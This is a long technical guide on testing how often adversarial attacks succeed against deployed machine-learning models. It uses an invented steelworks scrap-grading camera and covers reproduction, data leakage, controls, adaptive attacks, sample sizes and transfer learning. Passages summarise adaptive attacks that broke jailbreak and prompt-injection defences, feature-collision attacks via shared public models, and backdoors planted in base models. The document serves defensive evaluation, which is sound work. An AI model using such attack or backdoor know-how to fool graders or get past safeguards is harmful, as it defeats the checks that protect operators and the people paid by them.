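The average of the last column, 14%, does not describe any of these attackers. A supplier working alone would lose money at 2%, while an attacker with the pooled data would gain about 40 euros a load at 9%, before any later check caught the wrong grade. The 2% is the least certain of the three figures, because a model trained on 39 loads could change a great deal if the supplier started from a different public network. The engineers should repeat that row's test with several networks and use the highest rate they find, since a supplier who sees three grades a week can also try several networks and keep the one that works.

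## Designing and running the test on the use case's own data

Engineers can use a surrogate model to choose which arrangements of scrap to try. To find out how often an arrangement works, the steelworks has to photograph its own loads with its own camera and grade them with its own software. Preparing real loads is expensive, so the engineers should order the steps so that they catch mistakes early.

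1. State the claim and the success rate that would matter.
2. Reproduce the published result on its original data.
3. Draw test inputs from the deployment by time and source.
4. Run them through the real pipeline in an isolated copy.
5. Compare the attack with unmodified inputs, random changes and simple manipulations.
6. Adapt the attack to the deployment's defences and measure it on fresh inputs.

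### Stating the claim

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim about robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The same is true of a claim that an attack applies. With a threat model, the claim at the invented steelworks might be that a supplier who sees only its own invoices can profit by spending 50 euros a load to arrange poor scrap the way the paper suggests.

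A success is a poor load that the software grades too high. Inspectors catch 5% of these, so a success is worth 950 euros on average. The model already overgrades some poor loads without any effort from the supplier, so the arrangement pays only if it raises the share of overgraded loads by more than 50/950, or 5.3 percentage points. The engineers should write this figure down before the test, so that nobody can choose a threshold to suit the result.

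### Reproducing the published result first

If an attack fails on the steelworks' photographs of scrap, either it doesn't apply or the engineers set it up wrongly. Running it on the paper's own data first helps them tell which. If it fails on both datasets, they have failed to reproduce the paper's result and learned nothing about the steelworks. If it works on the paper's data but not on the scrap photographs, something about the deployment stopped it. If it works only on the scrap photographs, the steelworks has a weakness even though the engineers couldn't reproduce the paper's result.

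Failed reproductions are common. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) cites a survey of ten years of papers at leading security conferences, which found that 60% of the papers came without code and that 56% of the code and other materials that did exist would not run. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) selected 211 papers on defences against adversarial examples, all with public code, and could reproduce 46. Ghosh and colleagues found that many papers on detecting sabotage in plant data omit the code, the trained models or the details of preprocessing, so engineers in industrial plants may have even more trouble. Rebuilding the missing parts takes time. Carlini and colleagues mention a review of defences in which re-implementing the defences took five times as long as testing them.

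A reproduction can also run correctly and still give a different result from the published one. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (2024) reports such differences and links them to changes in software since the original study. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tested whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, distinguishes runs that carried out the right experiment but missed the published figure from runs that measured the wrong thing or never started. For seven papers, a setting in a released file differed from the one in the paper, so engineers should compare the two before attributing a different result to the attack.

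If a test's result differs from the published one, someone who finds the cause can check whether it matters in their own deployment. *Forging Tree-Ring* describes how Hwang and colleagues tried to reproduce results for Tree-Ring, a watermark for generated images. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random marked image above a random unmarked one. Without an attack, they closely matched the original result, but when they rotated the images, the AUC was 0.463, about as good as guessing, compared with 0.935 in the original paper. They traced the gap to the fact that rotating an image's pixels does not rotate the internal representation that carries the watermark.

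Once the engineers have reproduced the paper's attack, they can change the paper's setting to match their own, one change at a time. The invented figures below show what the results might look like.

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The paper's pictures and network | 94% |
| The paper's pictures, the steelworks' type of network | 88% |
| The steelworks' photographs and model, any pixel can change | 71% |
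| The same, but only changes a supplier could make | 5% |

In this example, the attack works only slightly less well on scrap photographs than on the paper's pictures. Most of the drop in its effectiveness comes from limiting the attacker to changes that can occur at the gate.

### Drawing test loads by time and source

Researchers often split their data into training and test sets at random, which lets a model learn from examples newer than the ones it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on detectors of malicious Android apps, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. It scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). With random splits, two published detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. The same detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32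 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The harmless and malicious examples in each part of the test must come from the same period.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must match the share in real use, which they estimate at about 10% for Android apps.

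Breaking the rules can also change which detector looks best. With random splits and 90% malicious apps, the weaker of the two detectors scored 0.97, three times its realistic score. A third detector, based on deep learning, scored about the same as the stronger one under random splits but higher over the two years, at 0.64. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

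These experiments measured detection, but leakage between training and test data can also distort an attack test, since a model may resist attacks better on loads it has trained on. The engineers should test the model on loads delivered since its last retraining. They should also include every major supplier and report its results separately, because an average could hide one supplier whose scrap is easy to disguise.

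A test can also mislead if its harmless and malicious examples come from different sources. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a well-known detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6%, although its accuracy fell just from 99.4% to 98.0%. A link to Google Play was one of the five features that most strongly suggested a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. The steelworks could make a similar mistake if it photographed manipulated loads in a test yard and compared them with ordinary photographs from the gate.

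An unrealistic class ratio matters most when the test includes an alarm for manipulated loads. Suppose the alarm catches 99% of manipulated loads and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If half the test loads are manipulated, 99% of its alarms are correct. If there are 100 honest loads for every manipulated one, as in an example from Arp and colleagues, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones, and inspectors might start to ignore it.

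Wrong labels can make an attack look more successful than it is. If ten of 200 supposedly poor loads are actually good, the model may correctly grade them as good, and the test will count ten successful attacks. That adds five percentage points to the measured success rate, almost enough to make a useless attack look profitable. Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand where possible and keeping examples with uncertain labels in the test set. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded such examples, in their case apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged. These made up about 13% of the collection they sampled from, so even their realistic scores may be too high.

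Sometimes the model's input contains too little information to determine the correct label. Arp and colleagues examined a tool that looks for security flaws in program code but keeps only 50 tokens (words and symbols) of each snippet. The discarded part sometimes contained the line that determined whether there was a flaw. A photograph of a scrap load may likewise not show what determines its grade, so an inspector should grade the load after tipping it out rather than from the photograph.

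Arp and colleagues looked for ten such pitfalls in 30 papers from top security conferences and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and leakage affected 73%. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 more recent papers on language models and found at least one of nine pitfalls in each. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. In one of its experiments, leaking 20% of the test data into fine-tuning raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11.

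Engineers can recognise most of these mistakes by their effects.

| Mistake | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one load are in both the training and test data | Accuracy drops on loads from a later quarter | Split the data by load and date |
| The test has too many manipulated loads | Most alarms in daily use are false | Recalculate for the expected share of manipulated loads |
| Some recorded grades are wrong | Many unmodified loads count as successes | Have a second inspector grade the tipped load |
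| Manipulated and ordinary loads have different backgrounds | Results change when someone masks the background | Photograph every version at the gate |
| The engineers tuned the attack on the test loads | The success rate drops on new loads | Keep fresh loads for the final measurement |

### Running the real pipeline in an isolated copy

The test copy needs the same cropping and compression, model version, weight check and grading rules as the deployment. It must not be able to issue invoices or add to the training data, because a test load could then change what a supplier is paid, or its false grade could poison the model at the next retraining.

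Human behavior is harder to reproduce in a test than software. Crane operators who know about the test will look more carefully than usual, so the engineers could mix the manipulated loads with ordinary ones and tell only the operators' manager. Arp and colleagues recommend a trial under real conditions but accept that ethical or privacy concerns may rule one out. In that case, the engineers can use a simulation instead, provided they record what it leaves out.

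A company cannot copy a language model hosted by another company, and the provider may change the model without changing its name. Evertz and colleagues found that a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get it to produce content its developer prohibits) varied between versions and with quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. A tester should therefore record the exact version and the date, and run the attack and its controls close together in time.

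### Controls for the attack and for the test

Unmodified loads show how often the model overgrades poor scrap without any manipulation. Moving pieces at random shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect as the attack. A simple manipulation, such as putting good metal on top, shows whether a supplier has any reason to use the published method. The engineers should photograph each load in all these versions, so that differences between loads don't affect the comparison, and vary the order in case the light changes during the day.

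Arp and colleagues compared an intrusion detector made of many small neural networks with a simple rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window and flagged unusual numbers. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and the neural networks caught 88.2%. The rule did well because the recorded attack was very conspicuous, so the dataset could not show whether the more complicated detector was worth having.

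Random changes cannot replace an attack. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searches for one deliberately. Random changes can, however, expose a faulty attack, because a working attack should succeed more often than they do. It should also succeed more often when the attacker is allowed larger changes. If the attack fails either check, the engineers should look for an error in it before concluding that the model is robust.

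A more demanding check is to plant a known weakness in the model and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They take one test image and create two groups of altered copies, one changed only slightly and the other changed by the maximum amount the attacker is allowed. They then replace the network's last layer with a new one trained to tell the groups apart. If it does so perfectly, every copy in the second group is a successful attack on the new classifier. An attack that finds no successful alteration of the image there is too weak to show that the original classifier is robust.

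The attack that developers had used to test their own defence failed this check for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The check can be too easy, so they run a random search alongside the attack to see how often random guesses succeed.

Other tools check for technical faults in the attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) describes six automatic warning signs that a gradient attack failed because of how it was run. Such tools are useful even to experts, since *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that attacks designed for one defence can contain bugs.

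The steelworks can check its whole test in a similar way, by sending through a few loads that the model is known to overgrade and confirming that the test records them as successes. If it doesn't, a final count of zero successes wouldn't show that the attack fails.

### Adapting the attack to the defences

A published attack was designed without knowledge of the steelworks' cropping, weight check or crane operators, but a supplier may learn about all three and change the attack to get around them. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without such adaptive attacks as having very limited value, because existing attacks were tuned against older defences and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons.

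Image researchers learned some years ago to test a defence with attacks designed specifically for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses and then designed an attack around them. Work on language models has repeated the earlier mistake of not testing defences this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

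Fixed tests are still useful. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's work on its own models, calls them a valuable baseline but warns that they often miss what a resourceful attacker would do. A fixed test is enough to show that a deployment has a problem, but a deployment that passes still needs an adaptive test.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An assessor should therefore repeat the adaptive test with only the resources the deployment's own attacker would have. The test need not use much computing. The study also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, and people succeeded in every scenario where the fixed attacks had failed. The steelworks might likewise learn more from paying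 a retired scrap dealer to spend a week trying to fool the camera than from another month of computation.

Adapting an attack means trying many variants, and picking the best one inflates its measured success rate. Suppose the model overgrades 2% of poor loads even without an attack, and the engineers try 20 useless variants on the same 200 poor loads. If the results were independent, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one variant would reach 4% or more by luck. The engineers should choose the variant on practice loads and measure its success rate on loads they have not used before.

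When reporting results, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks works on it. This is the right measure of a model's weakness, but it can overstate how often a supplier would succeed. If two arrangements each work on 6% of loads, and never on the same ones, this method gives 12%, while a supplier who can't tell in advance which arrangement will work on a given load succeeds on only 6%.

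### How many loads the test needs

If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance that it fails on all of n independent loads is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no success:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the attack never succeeds in 100 loads, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 loads, as with the random audits. The steelworks only needs to show that the rate is below 5.3%, which takes 56 loads without a success. The engineers should therefore decide which rate matters before they decide how many loads to prepare. They should also fix that number before the test starts, because stopping as soon as the results look convincing would bias the estimate.

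Suppose they test 200 poor loads and get the following invented results.

| Version of the load | Loads overgraded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 4 | 2% |
| Pieces moved at random | 5 | 2.5% |
| Published attack, not adapted | 6 | 3% |
| Published attack, adapted | 12 | 6% |
| Good metal on top | 24 | 12% |

If the engineers had not tested the adapted version, they would have concluded that the published attack was hardly better than moving pieces at random. The last row shows a simpler trick that works twice as often, which they would otherwise have missed.

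The 6% is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small rates. If r is the observed rate, n the number of loads and z = 1.96, its limits are

[r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 12 successes in 200 loads, the interval is (0.0696 ± 0.0343) / 1.0192, or 3.5% to 10.2%. The simpler formula r ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n) gives 2.7% to 9.3%, but with no successes its interval would have zero width, which would wrongly imply that 200 failures prove the attack can never work.

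The supplier's profit depends on how much the attack raises the overgrading rate above that of loads as delivered. Suppose two loads were overgraded in both versions, ten only with the adapted attack and two only as delivered. If the attack had no effect, each of the 12 loads that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and ten or more would be overgraded only with the attack about 2% of the time. So the attack probably does increase overgrading. The estimated increase is 4 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3. At 4 points the supplier would lose 12 euros a load, but the interval includes the break-even point of 5.3, so it's still unclear whether the attack is profitable. If the increase stayed at 4 points, the engineers would need about 1,400 loads to show that it was below 5.3.

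### Why ten photographs are not ten trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but ten photographs of one load tend to succeed or fail together. The number of independent trials that the photographs are worth is roughly

number of photographs / (1 + (m − 1)·c),

where m is the number of photographs per load and c is the correlation between the results for the same load. With 20 loads, ten photographs of each and a correlation of 0.8, the 200 photographs are worth about 24 independent ones.

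Counting each photograph as an independent trial can make a weak test look convincing. If none of the 200 photographs of 20 loads fooled the model, counting photographs would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack's success rate. If the attack always succeeds or fails on all the photographs of a load together, only the 20 loads count, and the bound is 13.9%. Extra photographs still help show how much the light or the camera angle matters.

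Loads can depend on each other too, for example when they arrive on the same sunny day or from the same supplier, so the engineers should spread the test over several weeks and suppliers. In a poisoning test, each independent trial is a complete training run. If the engineers poison one copy of the model and try it on 200 loads, they learn a lot about that copy but little about how often the poisoning would succeed if they repeated the training.

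As in a surrogate test, an interval applies only to the attack the engineers tried and the version of the system they tested. It accounts for chance in which loads were chosen, but not for a better attack that a supplier may devise later. Cox and Bunzel argue that testing every possible attack is infeasible.

### Private data, public benchmarks and what to disclose

Preparing each load costs the invented steelworks 50 euros, so 56 loads cost 2,800 euros and 1,400 cost 70,000. The supplier would lose money on the adapted attack at its estimated success rate, so the larger test is hard to justify. The engineers can save money by editing archived photographs first and preparing real loads only for the variants that look promising.

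Even with public data, researchers have to limit how much they process. Pendlebury and colleagues estimated that processing their whole collection of more than 8.5 million apps could take three years on their computers, so they used a sample that kept a realistic share of malware in each month.

Anyone can repeat an experiment on a public benchmark and compare methods on the same examples. But Arp and colleagues warn that researchers gradually learn the peculiarities of a well-known dataset and design methods that suit it. They recommend adding recent data from the intended application. Tests on private data come closer to answering the company's question, but outsiders cannot check the result, and a company may prefer not to publish an embarrassing one.

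Using both public and private data reduces these problems. Itzhakev and colleagues tested their attacks on two public datasets, one about hateful Twitter users and one about intensive-care patients, and on a company's private data about video transmission quality. Other researchers can check the method on the public datasets, while the private one gives some idea of whether it works in a commercial setting. A company could also let an outside tester examine its data on site under a confidentiality agreement.

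Whichever data a study uses, readers need certain details to judge whether it is relevant to their own deployment.

| What to disclose | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget | Compare the attacker with their own |
| Dates and sources of the data, and any examples left out | Look for leakage and unrepresentative samples |
| Preprocessing, exact model version and attack settings | Reproduce the result or explain a difference |
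| Numbers of attempts and successes, what counts as one trial, and where success is measured | Calculate rates and intervals for themselves |
| Results for the controls and every variant tried, including failures | See what the attack adds and how much selection took place |
| Code that runs on a public dataset | Check that the attack works before trying it on their own data |

Most of this reveals no trade secrets. The steelworks could report that an adapted attack succeeded on 12 of 200 poor loads from nine suppliers over 13 weeks without naming a supplier or a price. A detailed description of the arrangement that worked would help other suppliers cheat, so the steelworks could describe the change only in general terms until it had fixed the weakness.

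## Using transfer learning when the use case has little data

A new site may not have enough loads even for a 56-load test. Suppose the invented steelworks opens a second yard with its own camera and a different mix of suppliers. After a month it has 100 graded photographs from the new yard, and the engineers have not manipulated any loads there. At the old yard, they have tried one arrangement on 1,000 poor loads. They want to know how much they can learn about the new yard from those results, or from a model that someone trained elsewhere.

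Transfer learning is a well-established way to train an accurate model from few examples. *Transfer Learning for Security* (Li, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in security and finds it mainly in intrusion detection and malware classification, where engineers adapt a detector to a different network or to newer attacks. The survey does not cover estimating how often an attack on a model would succeed in another use case. Researchers have measured how much robustness a model keeps when it is adapted to a new task, but using transfer learning to estimate an attack's success rate in one use case from its success rate in another is still only a proposal.

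### A bound on error in a new domain

A domain is a source of data with its own mix of inputs, such as one yard. The source domain has plentiful data and the target domain has little. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that, for a model that sorts inputs into two classes,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error.

Two models of the same type may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair. If two graders disagree on 10% of loads at the old yard and 25% at the new one, and no other pair differs by more, this term is 15 percentage points. The best joint error is the lowest sum of error rates in the two domains that any single model of that type could achieve. If the model with the lowest sum is wrong on 1% of loads at each yard, this term is 2 percentage points. A deployed model with an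 error rate of 5% at the old yard is then wrong on at most 5 + 15 + 2 = 22% of loads at the new one.

The proof compares the deployed model with the best joint model. At the new yard, the deployed model can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at the new yard at most 15 points more often than at the old yard, where they can disagree only when at least one is wrong. Adding these error rates and the 15 points gives the bound.

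The 22% bound limits the average error on ordinary loads, not an attack's success rate. If 1% of loads are manipulated and the model misgrades every one, they add only one percentage point to the average error, so an attack could always work without exceeding the bound. The engineers could treat the manipulated loads as the target domain, but they would need photographs of such loads to estimate the divergence and correct grades to estimate the joint error. The supplier could then arrange the loads differently, which would create another domain.

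### Fine-tuning a surrogate on a few local examples

If an outside vendor runs the new yard's model and won't share it, the engineers can build a surrogate. They take the old yard's model, replace its last layer, train it on 80 of the new photographs and keep 20 to check its accuracy. They then look for arrangements that fool the surrogate.

The method needs labelled loads of every grade, and a small sample makes the surrogate hard to check. If the surrogate correctly grades 18 of the 20 loads left out of training, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 70% to 97%. It is a warning sign if an arrangement fools one surrogate but not another trained on the same photographs in a different order.

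The length of training also affects how well a fine-tuned model resists attack. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary image model on Caltech-256, a collection of images of varied objects, and attacked it repeatedly during training. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end, while accuracy on unattacked images reached about 90%. Two surrogates built from the same photographs could therefore give different attack success rates if one trained for longer.

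A separate experiment tested fine-tuned models on pictures in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches instead of photographs. Accuracy on these pictures closely followed ordinary accuracy and showed no such decline. A model that performs well on a new yard's ordinary loads may therefore still be easy to attack.

### Reweighting results from the old yard

The engineers can also reuse the old yard's test results directly, giving more weight to loads that resemble those at the new yard. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test loads were beams and 100 were shredded sheet metal. The arrangement worked on 18 loads of beams (2%) and 12 of shredded metal (12%), or 3% overall. At the new yard, 9% of poor loads are beams and 91% are shredded metal.

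The weight of each load is its kind's share at the new yard divided by its share at the old one. For beams this is 0.09/0.90 = 0.1, and for shredded metal 0.91/0.10 = 9.1. The reweighted success rate is

(18 × 0.1 + 12 × 9.1) / 1,000 = 11.1%.

If the model never overgrades unmodified loads, the supplier breaks even at 5.3%. An arrangement that loses money at the old yard could then be profitable at the new one.

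The estimate is less precise than 1,000 loads would suggest, because it depends almost entirely on 100 of them. If w is the weight of a load, the effective sample size is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.1² + 100 × 9.1²) ≈ 121.

With 121 loads, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 6.7% to 17.9%. Using 1,000 as the sample size would give 9.3% to 13.2%, which is much too narrow.

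Reweighting assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of load at the new yard also appears in the old yard's test. If the new yard buys parts of dismantled ships and the old one never did, no weight can make up for the missing results. It also assumes that the arrangement works equally often on the same kind of scrap at both yards, and this could be false if the camera angles differ.

When loads don't fall into a few clear kinds, a classifier that predicts which yard a photograph came from can supply the weights. If it was trained on equally many photographs from each yard and gives a photograph an 80% probability of coming from the new yard, that photograph's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. But the classifier might learn to recognise the cameras, and would then separate the yards perfectly, leaving no overlap even if they bought identical scrap. The engineers should therefore base the weights on properties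 of the load, such as the kind and size of the pieces. A few very large weights, or a small effective sample size, are signs that the old results provide little evidence about the new yard.

### Aligning features by domain adaptation

Domain adaptation trains a model to use features that look similar in both domains. The survey by Li, Kundu and colleagues describes an adversarial version, in which two parts of the system are trained against each other and no attacker is involved. An extractor turns each photograph into features, a grader uses them to predict the grade, and a discriminator uses them to predict which yard the photograph came from. Training adjusts the extractor to make the grader more accurate and the discriminator less accurate. If the discriminator does no better than chance, it can no longer identify the yard from the features.

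The engineers would need the old yard's graded photographs and at least some ungraded ones from the new yard. Another company might refuse to share its original data. The survey describes a workaround in which the owner shares only a program that generates artificial data. The program is trained with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what it can reveal about any one record. But models trained on artificial data often fail on real data, so the workaround introduces another difference between domains.

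Making the domains look alike can also make the grades less accurate. Suppose 90% of loads are good at the old yard but only 50% at the new one. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both yards, the grader must label the same share of loads good at each. Whatever that share is, the error rates at the two yards must add up to at least 40 percentage points. The survey also describes the risk of negative transfer, in which irrelevant knowledge from the source makes the target model worse. The engineers can detect this by comparing the adapted model with one trained only on the new yard's photographs.

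Domain adaptation can provide a better surrogate, but even an accurate adapted model may rely on fragile features, so the engineers still have to test it with attacks. Much of the research also assumes that both domains contain the same classes. A detector of manipulated loads adapted under that assumption could miss a type of manipulation that nobody had tried at the old yard.

### How much robustness survives fine-tuning

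A company with few photographs might adapt a public model that already resists attacks and hope that the resistance survives. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* by adapting models trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, to CIFAR-10. They either retrained only the last layer or retrained the whole model on unaltered pictures, with a penalty for moving its internal features away from the original ones. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

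| Starting model and method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen except for the last layer | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust, frozen except for the last layer | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Robust, all retrained, almost no penalty | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| Robust, all retrained, larger penalty | 79.4% | 17.6% |

On its original task, the robust model was right on 22.8% of attacked pictures. It kept most of that robustness when its features stayed the same or nearly the same, but lost almost all of it when retraining was unrestricted. The steelworks fine-tunes on its own loads, which could therefore remove the protection it had hoped to get from a robust public model.

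When there were very few examples per class, retraining only the last layer of a robust model gave better accuracy, with and without an attack, than adversarial training on the new data. With more examples, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness. In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues added five layers to an ordinary model, which then seemed to withstand PGD on 6.6% of pictures, but a different attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Trying a second attack takes little effort and can expose this kind of false robustness.

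Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, explain mathematically when a frozen model remains robust. Let g(x) be the features that the frozen part computes from input x, and let the last layer give each class j the score Wⱼ·g(x), where Wⱼ is a list of weights. A permitted change δ cannot alter the predicted class y if, for every other class j,

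‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ < (score of y − score of j) / ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖.

Suppose a load scores 5 for "poor" and 2 for "good", and the distance between the two sets of weights is 2. An attack then has to move the features by at least (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5 to change the grade, so an attack that can move them by only 1.2 will fail.

Nern and colleagues turn this into a warning sign by measuring how far an attack can move each picture's features and averaging the results. They call this average the adversarial sensitivity score. The pictures need no labels, so the steelworks could use ungraded photographs from the new yard. The table shows the results for a robust model trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, with pixel changes of at most one brightness level. The score on ImageNet itself was 1.27.

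| New data | Sensitivity score before adaptation | Accuracy without attack, frozen | Accuracy under attack, frozen | Accuracy under attack, all retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes and buildings | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0.0% | 63.5% |

The same frozen model kept nearly all its accuracy under attack on one dataset and none on another, although its ordinary accuracy was similar on both. Part of the problem was image size. The researchers had enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels on each side. Enlarging them only to 128 raised accuracy under attack from about 16% to 57% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 86%. A change in how software resizes images could therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

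The score did not predict robustness after full retraining, because retraining changes the features. Full retraining was not always better than freezing. Under a stronger attack, a robust model trained on CIFAR-100 kept 42.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when frozen, but only 3.9% after full retraining. A low score does not guarantee that a frozen model is robust, since the attack used to measure the score may have missed a more damaging change. Because there were only three new datasets for each model, the score is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating a success rate.

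Few companies start from a robust model. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all widely used public models are non-robust. Adversarial training during fine-tuning can add robustness, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task. One model fine-tuned to recognise types of aircraft, using attacks that changed pixels by up to 4 levels, reached only 6.4% accuracy even without an attack. Starting with unaltered pictures and gradually increasing the attack's strength during training raised this to 58.6%, and raised accuracy under attack from 2.8% to 13.2%.

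The problem was less severe for Caltech's varied objects than for aircraft, which look much alike. Scrap grades also look alike, so the steelworks should check whether accuracy on unaltered pictures stays near zero in the early rounds of training, which Ngnawé and colleagues identified as a warning sign. With only a few grades, the equivalent sign would be accuracy no better than guessing.

Whether to look for a robust starting model depends partly on the resources available for fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 public models on six tasks with little training data, using adversarial fine-tuning for all of them. Robust models did best when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer, but ordinary models trained on large labelled datasets did best when there was enough computation. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient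 Adversarial Training*, report that updating about 5% of a model's parameters, chosen for their influence on robustness, can approach or surpass the results of full adversarial training. This could reduce the memory needed, but the company would still need suitable photographs.

Starting from a robust model can lower or raise accuracy on the new task. In the experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, models built from robust models were less accurate than those built from ordinary ones. But in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust ImageNet models often gave better accuracy on new tasks.

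Published robustness figures for fine-tuned models need the same scrutiny as any other attack results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three networks on four datasets and concluded that robustness depends on the data. That agrees with the larger studies, but some of the paper's figures are suspicious. One network's lowest accuracy on handwritten digits was 10.2% under a one-step attack and 69.6% under PGD, which repeats similar steps and should normally do more damage, so the PGD attack may not have been working properly.

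### Perturbations made on other kinds of image

An attacker may not need pictures from the target domain. Naseer and colleagues (2019), cited by Alecci and colleagues, found that perturbations computed using paintings, cartoons or medical images also fooled models trained on ImageNet. To test for this weakness, the engineers could add a published perturbation to archived photographs that their model grades correctly and count how many grades change. They need no local training data for this test. As a control, they should add random noise of the same strength.

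For a supplier who controls only the metal, the equivalent would be an arrangement of scrap that had fooled a grader at another plant. The engineers could copy it with their own scrap, so they would need to prepare a few loads but not search for a new arrangement.

### What attackers gain from a shared base model

Public models also help attackers. Nearly half the respondents to the 2023 survey by Grosse and co-workers fine-tuned third-party models. Nern and colleagues' analysis shows why freezing an ordinary public model is risky. If an attacker can alter a photograph of a poor load until the frozen model gives it the same features as a good load, the last layer must give both the same grade, whatever its weights. The attacker needs the public model and one photograph of a good load, but not the company's training data or its last layer.

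Bolun Wang and colleagues described an attack of this kind in 2018. It is less reliable when the company retrains the whole network, because the features the attacker computes are then out of date. But retraining does not necessarily remove the danger. John and Behmanush cite work by Ban and Dong (2022) on perturbations designed to exploit pretrained models.

The remedy can conflict with the advice for preserving robustness, because freezing a robust model keeps its protection but also keeps its features public. This may be acceptable if attacks can barely change those features, since the condition above holds even against an attacker who knows the whole model. Freezing an ordinary model also keeps its features public, but without that protection. The engineers at the steelworks can measure how well attacks transfer by crafting one on the public model alone and trying it on their fine-tuned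 model.

A shared model can also carry a backdoor, even if whoever planted it knew nothing about scrap grades. Suppose the public model converts any picture containing a certain blue label into the same unusual set of features. After the steelworks trains a new last layer, every load with that label will tend to get the same grade. A supplier who knows about the label can tell from one invoice whether that grade is a good one. Fine-tuning on loads without the label may leave the backdoor in place, just as clean examples do little to weaken other backdoors.

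Comparing a downloaded file's cryptographic fingerprint with the publisher's shows whether someone altered the file after publication, but not whether the publisher's own version is safe. The engineers can also place various labels and objects on dissimilar loads and look for any that always produce the same grade. Finding none would be weak evidence of safety, because they cannot try every trigger. Starting from a second public model with a different origin would give them a useful comparison, since the two models are unlikely to share a backdoor.

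### Confirming borrowed evidence with a small local sample

For the new yard, the engineers should use borrowed evidence to choose which tests to run, then confirm the results on local loads. The arrangement with a reweighted success rate of 11.1% is a good candidate. Arrangements that fooled a surrogate model, or the system at another plant that uses the same public model, are also worth trying. A low borrowed rate can move an arrangement down the list but is not enough to rule it out.

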